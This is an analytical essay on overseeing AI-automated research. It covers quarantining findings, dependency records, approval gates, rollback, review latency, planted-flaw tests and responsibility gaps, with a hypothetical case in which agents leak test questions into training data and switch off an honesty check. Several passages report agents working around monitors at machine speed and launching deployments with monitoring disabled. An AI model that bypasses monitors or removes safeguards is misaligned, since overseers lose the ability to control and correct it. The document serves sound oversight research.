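A company that waits alone may fall behind. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, while its chief executive wants the law to require 60 to 90, which suggests how little a company may be willing to do by itself. A law would bind Anthropic's American competitors, but not its Chinese ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan for slowing AI needs a policy on China, and discusses a deal that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

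Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would probably help for a while, but not indefinitely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that international coordination is likely necessary.

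The objection is much weaker against short delays for a few findings. Suppose a company adds ten findings a quarter to its training recipe and holds each one for two days before adding it. If none of them depends on another, the recipe is two days late. Even if each depends on the one before, the recipe is 20 days late. A company that can postpone a training run by six weeks can tolerate that delay, and a false finding in the recipe might do it more harm.

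### The cost to safety research

Delay can also make AI less safe. A company that holds back a better monitoring system for two weeks has to rely on the worse one in the meantime, and a nine-month lag on all AI research would deny alignment researchers the best tools too. Most proposals try to avoid this. Anthropic's wait applies only to research aimed at capabilities, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a version of a pause that moves the freed compute to safety research.

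An exemption for safety work requires someone to decide what counts as safety work, and the same training method may make a model both more honest and more capable. For their minimum share of safety compute, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and outputs, with limited exceptions, rather than have auditors make this decision. The aim is to leave companies little advantage in secretly using that compute for capabilities. Publication would also bring in more readers, which a waiting period can't do by itself.

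A blanket exemption would be a mistake because alignment research contains many of the findings that are hardest to check. It would make more sense to treat adding a safeguard differently from removing one. A company that adds a useless monitor wastes some money and perhaps gains some false confidence, but its old safeguards are still running. If it removes a safeguard because of a false finding, nothing takes that safeguard's place. A company could therefore let agents add checks immediately but require a person's approval before they switch any off.

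## Stopping a result before other work depends on it

Even an overseer who knows the subject and takes plenty of time will sometimes approve a false finding, and someone then has to stop people from relying on it. The military counterpart is aborting a strike, which a crew with an abort switch can do until the missile hits. A finding, by contrast, takes effect each time someone relies on it, so each use has its own deadline for stopping it.

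For research, the intervention condition requires the overseer to be able to stop a false finding before other work depends on it or, failing that, to trace everything that depends on it and correct it before it does harm. Switching off the agent that produced the finding does neither once the finding has been shared. In the leaked evaluation, the overseer could have shut down the first group of agents the next morning, but this would not have changed the training recipe or the new honesty grader. In their review of what AI agents can do, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

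### How fast an error spreads

Suppose that in each cycle, other agents turn every new result into *b* further results. A false finding has *b* direct descendants after one cycle, those have *b*² descendants of their own after the next, and so on. If somebody discovers the error after *k* cycles, the number of tainted results is at most

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*k* = *b*(*b*^*k* − 1) / (*b* − 1),

or simply *k* if *b* is 1. In the leaked evaluation, three groups of agents had used the finding by the next morning, so *b* is 3 and a cycle lasts a day.

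| New results per result each day | Tainted after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 254 |
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 3,279 |

These figures are upper limits, because the formula counts a result twice if it depends on the false finding by two routes, and it ignores the limit on how many agents a company has. After 29 days at three uses a day, it gives about 100 trillion tainted results, which is absurd. Over a few days, though, it is a fair guide to how quickly the cleanup becomes unmanageable.

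Finding the error after six days instead of seven cuts the total from 3,279 to 1,092. Limiting reuse is more dependable, because if *b* stays below 1, the total never exceeds *b*/(1 − *b*), however long the error goes unnoticed. For example, if each result leads to half a new result on average, *b* is 0.5 and the limit is one.

Many of the results the formula counts will also turn out to be sound. If only one use in three depends on the finding being true, about seven of the 3,279 suspect results are wrong after a week. Checking all of them at twenty minutes each would take 1,093 hours. But a checker can instead start with the three direct uses, expect to find one of them wrong, and ignore everything that descends from the other two. Continuing this way takes about 21 checks, or seven hours. This works only if someone recorded beforehand which results used which.

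### Quarantine

A company can quarantine a new finding, keeping it where other agents cannot read it until somebody has confirmed it. This sets *b* to zero while the quarantine lasts. However, quarantine mostly delays sound work. If one finding in ten is false, the other nine are held up unnecessarily. Agents can still experiment with the finding if everything they derive from it stays in quarantine too. If the finding proves false, the company deletes it and everything derived from it, and loses only the compute used for that work.

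Agents can easily leak a finding accidentally. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, the agents read one another's results throughout, which is probably partly why they worked so fast. A quarantine that covered a results folder but not the agents' messages, shared notes and memory files would not have held back any findings.

Errors may also take longer to surface than anyone is willing to wait. Science Chronicle (2025) describes a study of COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints (papers posted before peer review) and 139 days for journal articles. A two-week quarantine would have released more than half of those preprints before they were retracted. The comparison is rough, because some of that time was presumably spent on paperwork and agents may find errors faster than people do. But it suggests that a quarantine short enough for a company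 to tolerate will miss many important errors, so another safeguard has to deal with them after release.

### Dependency records

A dependency record lists the data, code, models and earlier findings that went into each result. If a finding turns out to be false, the overseer can look up everything that depends on it. Keeping such records should take less effort with agents than with people, because software already logs most of what agents do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list these logs as one way automation could improve oversight, since they make an agent's work easier to audit than the same work done by a person.

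However, logs are better at recording which files agents used than why they acted. In the leaked evaluation, the new training recipe contains the method's code, and the honesty grader is a model trained with the method, so a program could find both uses. The agents that switched off the old honesty check relied on the project's conclusion but used none of its files, so the only trace of that dependence is a sentence or two in a transcript. An automatic record would probably include two of the three uses and omit the most dangerous one. A company could require agents to name the findings they rely on whenever they change a safeguard, but an agent might leave one out.

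The overseer also has to trace the problem back to the shared store and check the other projects that took training data from it. Their tests may be spoiled too, even though none of these projects builds on the finding that exposed the problem, and other work may depend on each of them.

A complete record of what each result depends on can also be unhelpful. Nearly everything at an AI company depends on the same few base models and code libraries, so a flaw in one of them would make nearly every result suspect. The overseer would then need to judge which results the flaw could plausibly have changed, because the record shows only which results depend on the flawed component.

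### Gates before costly steps

A gate is a point where software will not continue without approval. A company can put gates in front of the few steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a large training run, and let agents work freely up to them. This takes much less of the reviewers' time than holding every finding for review. The company still wastes the cheap experiments that relied on a false finding, but it catches the error before the expensive step.

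Dollar cost is a poor guide to where the gates belong. In the leaked evaluation, a gate based only on the price of compute would have stopped the change to the recipe, which did little damage. It would also have let agents switch off the old honesty check, because doing so cost nothing.

Price limits on single runs are also easy to bypass. If runs above $100,000 need approval, an agent can spend $200,000 on twenty runs of $10,000 each without approval, possibly just because small runs are a sensible way to work. A limit on each project's total spending would prevent this.

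Some agents work around restrictions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors generally block only one action at a time, so agents can keep trying alternatives at machine speed. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Stricter blocking is possible but would plausibly slow the research. Users can also change what the blocking software counts as risky and add exceptions, and companies caution that the software "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

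It is also hard to know which steps are reversible. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that people can trace its work, detect its failures and recover from them safely. They find that such evidence is often incomplete or comes from test environments that researchers can reset. A working company can't be reset, so a step that looks reversible probably belongs behind a gate until somebody has reversed one like it.

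### Withdrawing a published result

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. In the propagation model, this is a single cycle with *b* = 2.

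OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, replaced an outdated citation and clarified assumptions and dependencies. Altogether, the company withdrew or changed 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the collection. A spokesperson said the process was iterative, as with any research manuscript.

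A recall within a day is impressive, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. One company controlled all the manuscripts, mathematicians normally state which earlier results a proof uses, and outsiders had had less than a day to build on the three papers. One day of scrutiny also reveals little about the other 719.

OpenAI released the manuscripts before it had finished checking them. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's notice that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A formalised result has a proof that a computer can check. The notice works as a very weak quarantine, because it warns people who might build on an unformalised result but nothing prevents them from doing so. In exchange, OpenAI got thousands of potential unpaid reviewers. This may be a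 reasonable trade for pure mathematics, where a false theorem rarely does immediate harm, but it would be a bad one for a finding about how to keep a model honest.

Withdrawing a finding works much less well once it has spread. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that reported "large positive" effects of ChatGPT on students' performance. Other authors had cited it hundreds of times by the time the publisher retracted it over doubts about its reliability. The retraction does not correct the papers that cite it unless their authors learn of it and check whether their own conclusions still hold.

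Software that reads the literature can miss a retraction too. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the team of Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and current models may check more carefully. But a better model would still have trouble with a finding that it copied into its notes before the retraction. Inside a company, a recall would have to cover those notes as well as the original document, which again requires a record of who read what.

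### Rollback and retraining

If a false finding has already changed something, the company has to reverse the change. This is usually easy for code, because version control keeps every earlier state. Turning the old honesty check back on would take minutes. But the company would then have to run it on every model that had passed while it was off, and could do so only if it had kept those models.

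Researchers can sometimes repair a spoiled evaluation without running it again. Epoch AI plans for this in a benchmark built from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If a future model might have seen solutions during training, the testers can remove all problems solved before its training cutoff and compare every model on the rest. The same repair works for the leaked evaluation if the records show which 800 questions leaked, but the results would be less precise. With only 200 questions left, the deception rate would have to fall from 18% to about 12% before anyone could confidently distinguish the improvement from chance.

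Trained models are much harder to repair. Training spreads the influence of each example across billions of weights, and there is no reliable way to remove it. The dependable remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the error, and repeat the training from there. Suppose a 60-day run costs $100 million, spread evenly, and the company discovers on day 50 an error that entered on day 20. It has to repeat 30 days of training, which costs $50 million. If it saves a checkpoint only every five days, it may have to repeat up to five more days, for about another $8 million. If the error was in the training recipe from the first day, the company has to start again.

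By day 50 the company has also spent $83 million on the run, so the people who decide whether to roll back have a strong motive to conclude that the error is harmless. A rollback also fixes only that one model. Any training data it has generated and any models it has graded in the meantime need to be rolled back too.

Companies do sometimes accept delays of this sort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until new safeguards were in place. The blog thezvi, which quotes the exchange, raises the question of whether OpenAI also reverted its other models. This matters because a pause prevents new damage and gives people time to decide about a rollback, but leaves the weights as they are, including any damage already done.

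### How long stopping takes

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report their time-to-review-and-patch, which is the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that.

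The three delays add up to at most two hours and 48 minutes, and nearly 90% of that came after a person had started looking. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. Reviewers need some time to work out what has happened, since a false alarm can waste an expensive run. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that reviewers should either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes, though a substantial share of reviews take much longer. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would shorten the dangerous part of the delay but interrupt more harmless runs.

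During those 2.5 hours, an agent and every agent that reads its output can keep working. If each result had been reused in three new ones within half an hour, there would have been time for five rounds of reuse, which could have tainted up to 363 further results. Nothing suggests that this happened in OpenAI's case, but the example shows why a response time that would be excellent in most human institutions may be slow in automated research.

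Pistillo and colleagues also see the measure as a warning for governments. If a surge of flags lengthens the delays, the human reviewers are probably overloaded and officials may need to step in. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators, who now check on companies intermittently, lack suitable tools for intervening in what agents do. Two American bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers. An order to shut agents down, like an overseer's stop button, would still leave the agents' earlier results in use.

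The measure needs some adjustment for findings. The fix for a misbehaving agent may be complete when the run ends, but the time for a false finding should be counted until somebody has checked or repaired the last piece of work that depends on it. By that standard, OpenAI's three manuscripts took about a day, assuming nobody outside had used them. The invented training run would take 30 days from the discovery of the error, in addition to the 30 days before the discovery.

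### How much gets past every check

A company could have a short time-to-review-and-patch and still have poor control, because the measure averages only the problems that somebody flags. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose also planting flaws, such as a code change that secretly opens a back door, and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

The share of flaws that escape both the monitors and the human reviewers depends heavily on whether people examine everything or only what the monitors flag. Suppose the monitors miss 20% of planted flaws and people miss 30% of the ones they look at. If people independently examined everything, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% would escape. But people mostly see what the monitors flag. Even if they read every flag, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% would escape, because nobody looks at the flaws the monitors miss. At Anthropic, people open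 about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so the actual escape rate depends mostly on how well the software between the monitors and the reviewers picks out the serious ones.

American regulators already require such tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto live airport X-ray screens to see how often its officers spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know, alongside those of real patients, and face sanctions if they fail.

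Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agent work to see what the reviewers miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work. Chan and colleagues find little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They suggest retrospectives on how effective a company's oversight has been, though they consider these the most laborious of their proposed measures for tracking oversight. The labour may be worthwhile, because retrospectives could reveal kinds of errors that nobody would have thought to plant in a test.

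Pistillo and colleagues expect planted flaws to make detection seem better than it is, because reviewers who suspect a test are likely to look harder than usual. Small tests also leave considerable uncertainty. Even if reviewers and monitors catch all 50 planted flaws, the result is still compatible with an escape rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

If testers plant a false finding in research and reviewers miss it, other agents may build on it before the testers retract it. To run the test safely, the testers would need a quarantine or a good dependency record. A company could also let a harmless false finding spread deliberately, as a drill. For example, it could plant the claim that a certain formatting change speeds up a test by 2%, let agents use it for a day, and then order its recall. The share of dependent work that still contained the finding a day after the recall would measure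 the intervention condition quite directly. That share would include uses that exist only in an agent's reasoning, provided that somebody reads enough transcripts to find them.

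## Responsibility that can be traced to a person

The responsibility condition requires somebody to answer for the damage a false finding causes, even after the company has recalled the finding and repaired the work that depended on it. Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument has four steps.

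1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between different actions.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this requirement. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is in control. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. It may also work too fast, or with too much information, for anyone to supervise.
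4. Nobody then has enough control over what the machine does, so blaming anyone would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The programmers did nothing wrong, since a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. He rejects the remedy of having an expert approve every diagnosis, because nobody would need the program if an expert were always available. AI companies do have experts, but not enough to check everything that 30,000 agents do.

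Matthias also thinks it doesn't help to know how often a machine fails, because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. This standard seems too strict, and it would be a problem for overseers, who know their agents mainly through success rates. A surgeon who knows that an operation fails 3% of the time can't predict which patients it will fail, but is still responsible for the decision to operate.

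Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes the stronger claim that it is wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and the more the aircraft decides for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The aircraft can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to be responsible.

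That requirement comes from the respect owed to people an army kills, and most research does not involve killing anyone. Sparrow's remarks about human approval apply more directly. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the display is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for firing. An overseer who approves a result based on an agent's summary is in much the same position.

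The third step of the argument fits the leaked evaluation badly, though. Blame usually requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm, just as a driver need not know which child will run into the road. Test questions often leak into training data, and a short script can catch exact copies, so this kind of error was foreseeable even though nobody could have predicted that an agent would copy those 800 questions from that particular store. The gap is more plausible for errors that nobody has thought of yet. Even then, somebody decided how much to rely on the result before anyone had tested it further.

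### Tracing an outcome to an earlier choice

The tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answers the argument by allowing responsibility to rest on a decision made before the failure. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, an overseer may be unable to judge sixty results in an afternoon and still be responsible for having agreed to judge them.

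The condition requires at least one person who designs or uses a system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The condition is not met if, for example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

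To apply this to the leaked evaluation, suppose an engineer maintains the shared store of examples, and managers expect each overseer to clear 24 results in an eight-hour day, which leaves twenty minutes per result.

| Who | Understanding of the evidence and its effects | Awareness of having to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher who set the task and approved the result | Could have asked where the training data came from | Yes |
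| The research agents | Do not count, because the condition requires a human | Do not count |
| The engineer who maintains the store | Knew it held test questions, but not who was using them | Probably not |
| The people whose agents reused the result | Knew the new uses, but not the evidence | For their own projects only |
| The managers who set the pace | Could have found out that reviews were too short | In a general way |

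Nobody clearly meets this criterion, though the researcher comes closest. The researcher meets it if "in a position to understand" means only that the information was available on request, but probably doesn't if the phrase also means having a realistic chance of thinking to ask while 23 other results are waiting. The looser reading has the same weakness as the UN text whose standard is only that a weapon's effects "can be understood".

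The strict reading shifts responsibility towards the managers, whose much earlier decisions made a careless approval likely. Holding them responsible is fair only if they knew how short the reviews were or could easily have found out. If a company recorded how long each approval took and showed its managers the figures, they would have little excuse for not knowing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a pilot who has to check before takeoff that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have to make this check possible. A prospective overseer could likewise ask whether they will be able to see the training data and whether they can refuse a result without asking permission. If the review software hides the answers, more of the responsibility lies with the people who chose it.

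### Four kinds of gap

Some of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own actions to one another, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

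They add that culpability gaps are older than AI. In a large bureaucracy, so many people may contribute to a bad outcome that none of them is clearly at fault, which is known as the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the supposed AI gap is either this problem or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

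A company can close one of these gaps and leave another open. After the leaked evaluation, it might find that the researcher was careless and reprimand them. But if the next overseer still gets twenty minutes per result and doesn't know what is in the store, the active responsibility gap is as wide as before. This gap is the most important of the four for oversight, because closing it prevents harm. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation, which suggests that a sense of responsibility changes behaviour.

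### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, claims the opposite, that AI produces too much responsibility. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The parents may still ask the driver for an account of what happened, and a driver who dismissed the death as none of their concern would wrong the parents. The driver's answer can be as short as "I did my best, and it was beyond my control".

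Sharing this kind of responsibility doesn't reduce it. In another of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds a car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and the owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the engineer and the owner must each answer for all of it. By the same reasoning, if the leaked evaluation harmed someone, every human in the table who had a duty to guard against such errors would have to answer for the harm.

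Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because in practice nobody can call everyone to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for somebody to volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm by AI simply by saying so. The usual objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that it doesn't have to, because the volunteer was already answerable and the declaration only gives others permission to turn to that person.

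This gives a signature on a research result a real function, which is to identify one person in a group as responsible. But the permission has to be voluntary, and a junior researcher who signs because the approval software requires a name has hardly given it voluntarily.

Matthias and Kiener could both be right, since there may be nobody to blame for a harm but many people who owe an explanation. They disagree about whether explanations are enough. Kiener suspects that a fair practice of answering for harms would leave little need for blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blame is useful, because people who always have an excuse take less care, and their victims are less likely to get compensation. In a company racing to release a model, having to explain an approval later probably wouldn't outweigh the pressure to give it. But fear of blame also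 gives people a reason to hide their errors.

### Blaming the nearest person

A company that does look for someone to blame may choose the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

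Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and let more water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, and the available readings suggested too much water. The operators therefore switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

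A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running. The managers had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

The leaked evaluation has some of the same features. The summary omitted the source of the training data, much as the control room lacked the indicator its operators needed, and the managers had set a pace that discouraged questions. Still, the researcher had more control than the operators did. No alarms were sounding, and one message to the agents could have delayed the approval by a day. It would be fair to assign the researcher some of the blame, but not all of it.

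Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, suggest a useful test, which is whether the person who signs off on an AI system's work has the evidence, the time and the powers to act. These correspond to the knowledge, deliberation and intervention conditions, so the responsibility condition depends on the other three. A company that names a responsible overseer without meeting those three conditions has mostly created a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

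### Records and owners

An audit trail records what happened, including which agent ran which code on which data. It does not establish responsibility, though the two are easily confused because both make an outcome "traceable". After the leaked evaluation, a complete log could show within an hour how the 800 questions got into the training data, but not whether anyone who approved the result had understood it.

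A log does help determine whom to ask. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to a different source of responsibility. If the researcher never told the agents to keep test questions out of the training data, the specification failed. If an agent ignored that instruction, compliance failed, and the person to ask is whoever judged the agent reliable enough for the job. If the log plainly showed test questions in the training data and the researcher didn't look, inspection failed. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets an agent's task has to answer for the outcome even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

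Logs alone can't answer some questions. Li and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the records must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same records doesn't help. Their everyday example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so someone has to search the literature. In alignment research, a log can record every answer a model gave to an honesty test without showing whether the test measures honesty. A person has to judge whether it does and be prepared to defend that judgement.

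*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes which judgements should have an owner. It discusses AutoResearch, a small public tool in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. The human edits only a file of instructions. The agent has taken over the search, but people still have to decide on the objective, what the agent may do, what counts as evidence, how much computing to allow, how to verify a result and when to release it. He and colleagues want researchers to publish logs, records of where the data came from, and a map of who had which role. In their view, these records support human accountability, which "can only be obscured or disclosed".

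By this standard, the problem with the leaked evaluation was that nobody was responsible for keeping test questions out of training data across all the projects that used the store. The researcher was responsible for only one project, and the engineer only for keeping the store running.

### What authors answer for

Scientific journals have long dealt with shared responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, requires each author to contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data and analysis, help write the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An accountable author makes sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy of any part. Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for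 the other parts. AI tools can't be authors, because they can't take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI companies, in which whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers for all of it. Under both rules, a team can divide up the expertise but not the accountability, and nobody can escape responsibility by blaming the AI. Li and colleagues report a case in which a tribunal rejected that excuse. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

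The rules differ over people who only supervise. Under the medical editors' criteria, general supervision of a research group is not enough by itself to make someone an author, but the company rule does apply to supervisors. Suppose agents design a study, run it and write it up, and a manager skims the result and approves it. The manager is accountable under the company rule, but the study arguably has no author. Under the journals' rule, this would come to light because nobody could honestly sign. Holding the manager accountable is better than having nobody accountable, but it doesn't ensure that the manager understood the study, which is why Bodkin and colleagues add their audits of understanding.

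The journals' experience suggests that a signature alone is weak protection. Li and colleagues cite a count in which roughly one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. Those papers presumably had named authors who approved the final version, even though looking up a reference takes a minute. Authors who miss a false reference are unlikely to catch a subtle error in an agent's experiment.

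Journals have some means of enforcement, since readers can write to the editor, who can print a correction or retract the paper. Most findings inside an AI company never reach a journal, so the company has to provide its own critical readers and someone who can correct or retract findings.

### False assurances in alignment research

If a company adopts a method that is supposed to improve its model's mathematics and the method doesn't work, the model does poorly at mathematics and the company loses money, so it has good reason to check that the method works. If a safety finding is false, the company may still gain from an earlier release, while much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

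Suppose users ask the company's model a million questions a month that can elicit deceptive answers. Based on the leaked evaluation, the company expects about 42,000 deceptive answers, but the true number is about 170,000. The old training method would have produced 180,000, so the harm comes from what people did because they believed the finding, such as switching off the older honesty check or releasing a model they would otherwise have held back, and not from the new method making the model more deceptive. These people are therefore as much a part of the chain as the researcher who approved the finding, and arguably closer to the harm.

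The users never saw the two-page summary, so they didn't know there was a finding to doubt, whereas a scientist who reads a doubtful paper can decide not to rely on it. Kiener's kind of responsibility is a relationship between someone who owes an answer and someone entitled to ask for it. The parents in the lorry example know what happened and whom to ask. A user who acted on a deceptive answer may never find out that it was deceptive, let alone that a company had switched off a check.

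Outsiders sometimes discover such errors. Li and colleagues mention a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became public because a university researcher alerted the media. Anyone can look up a court judgment, but only the AI company can compare its test questions with its training data. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws that reach a trained model may be undetectable.

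Since the people harmed are unlikely to ask questions afterwards, somebody has to ask on their behalf before the company relies on the finding. This matters most when agents propose to remove a safeguard. The company could require one named person to explain to an outside auditor both the evidence for the new method and what the old safeguard caught. In the leaked evaluation, this knowledge was split between the researcher and the people who ran the old check, so one of them would have had to learn what the other knew. But naming a person in advance can't make up for poor control. If a false assurance led to a large enough disaster, no explanation or compensation would be adequate, even if everyone agreed on who owed it.

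## Predictable systems and unpredictable discoveries

People who answer for a system's work would like to know beforehand what it will do. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes made it a condition of control that technology be "predictable in its functioning, within certain understood parameters". Research seems to conflict with this condition, since people run experiments to find out what they don't already know. An experiment with two possible outcomes yields one bit of information on average if people think both equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if they are already 99% sure of one.

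Three premises together imply that the more useful an agent's research is, the less anyone controls the agent. The first is that people control a system only if they can predict its effects. The second is that a research agent's effects include its findings. The third is that a finding is worth having to the extent that nobody could predict it. The first premise is the weakest.

### What the weapons texts ask people to predict

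Drafts and position papers on weapons differ on what must be predictable. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) objected that the UN draft had dropped a duty to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable". By August, according to an ICRC working paper (2026), the draft applied similar words to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A missile can work exactly as designed and still have unexpected effects, for example because a school has opened next to the target. Roff and Moyes note that predicting outcomes also requires people to understand or control the place where the technology will operate.

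Heyns (2017) takes the strictest view, that a system is outside human control to the extent that it responds unpredictably. In 2023 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross called for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Their example, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), was weapons controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software". Every AI research agent is a product of machine learning, so by that standard none could be under control.

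A more recent position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is narrower. It would ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, such as some that keep learning after activation. It also accepts that the user of any autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The user has to judge in advance that every strike the weapon might make, over its whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. That judgment is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

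Even for weapons, people need to predict only a range of outcomes, not the exact one. An overseer of research can list which files an agent can change and who can read its results, even though they can't list every possible finding.

### Findings, conduct and reach

People overseeing a research agent might try to predict what it will find, how it will behave while looking, and how far its effects can spread. Perhaps only the last two need to be predictable. Many laboratories already work this way. A microbiologist may have no idea what a new strain will do, but follows known procedures in a sealed room that contains any unexpected effects. Permissions and budgets can similarly limit how far an agent's effects spread.

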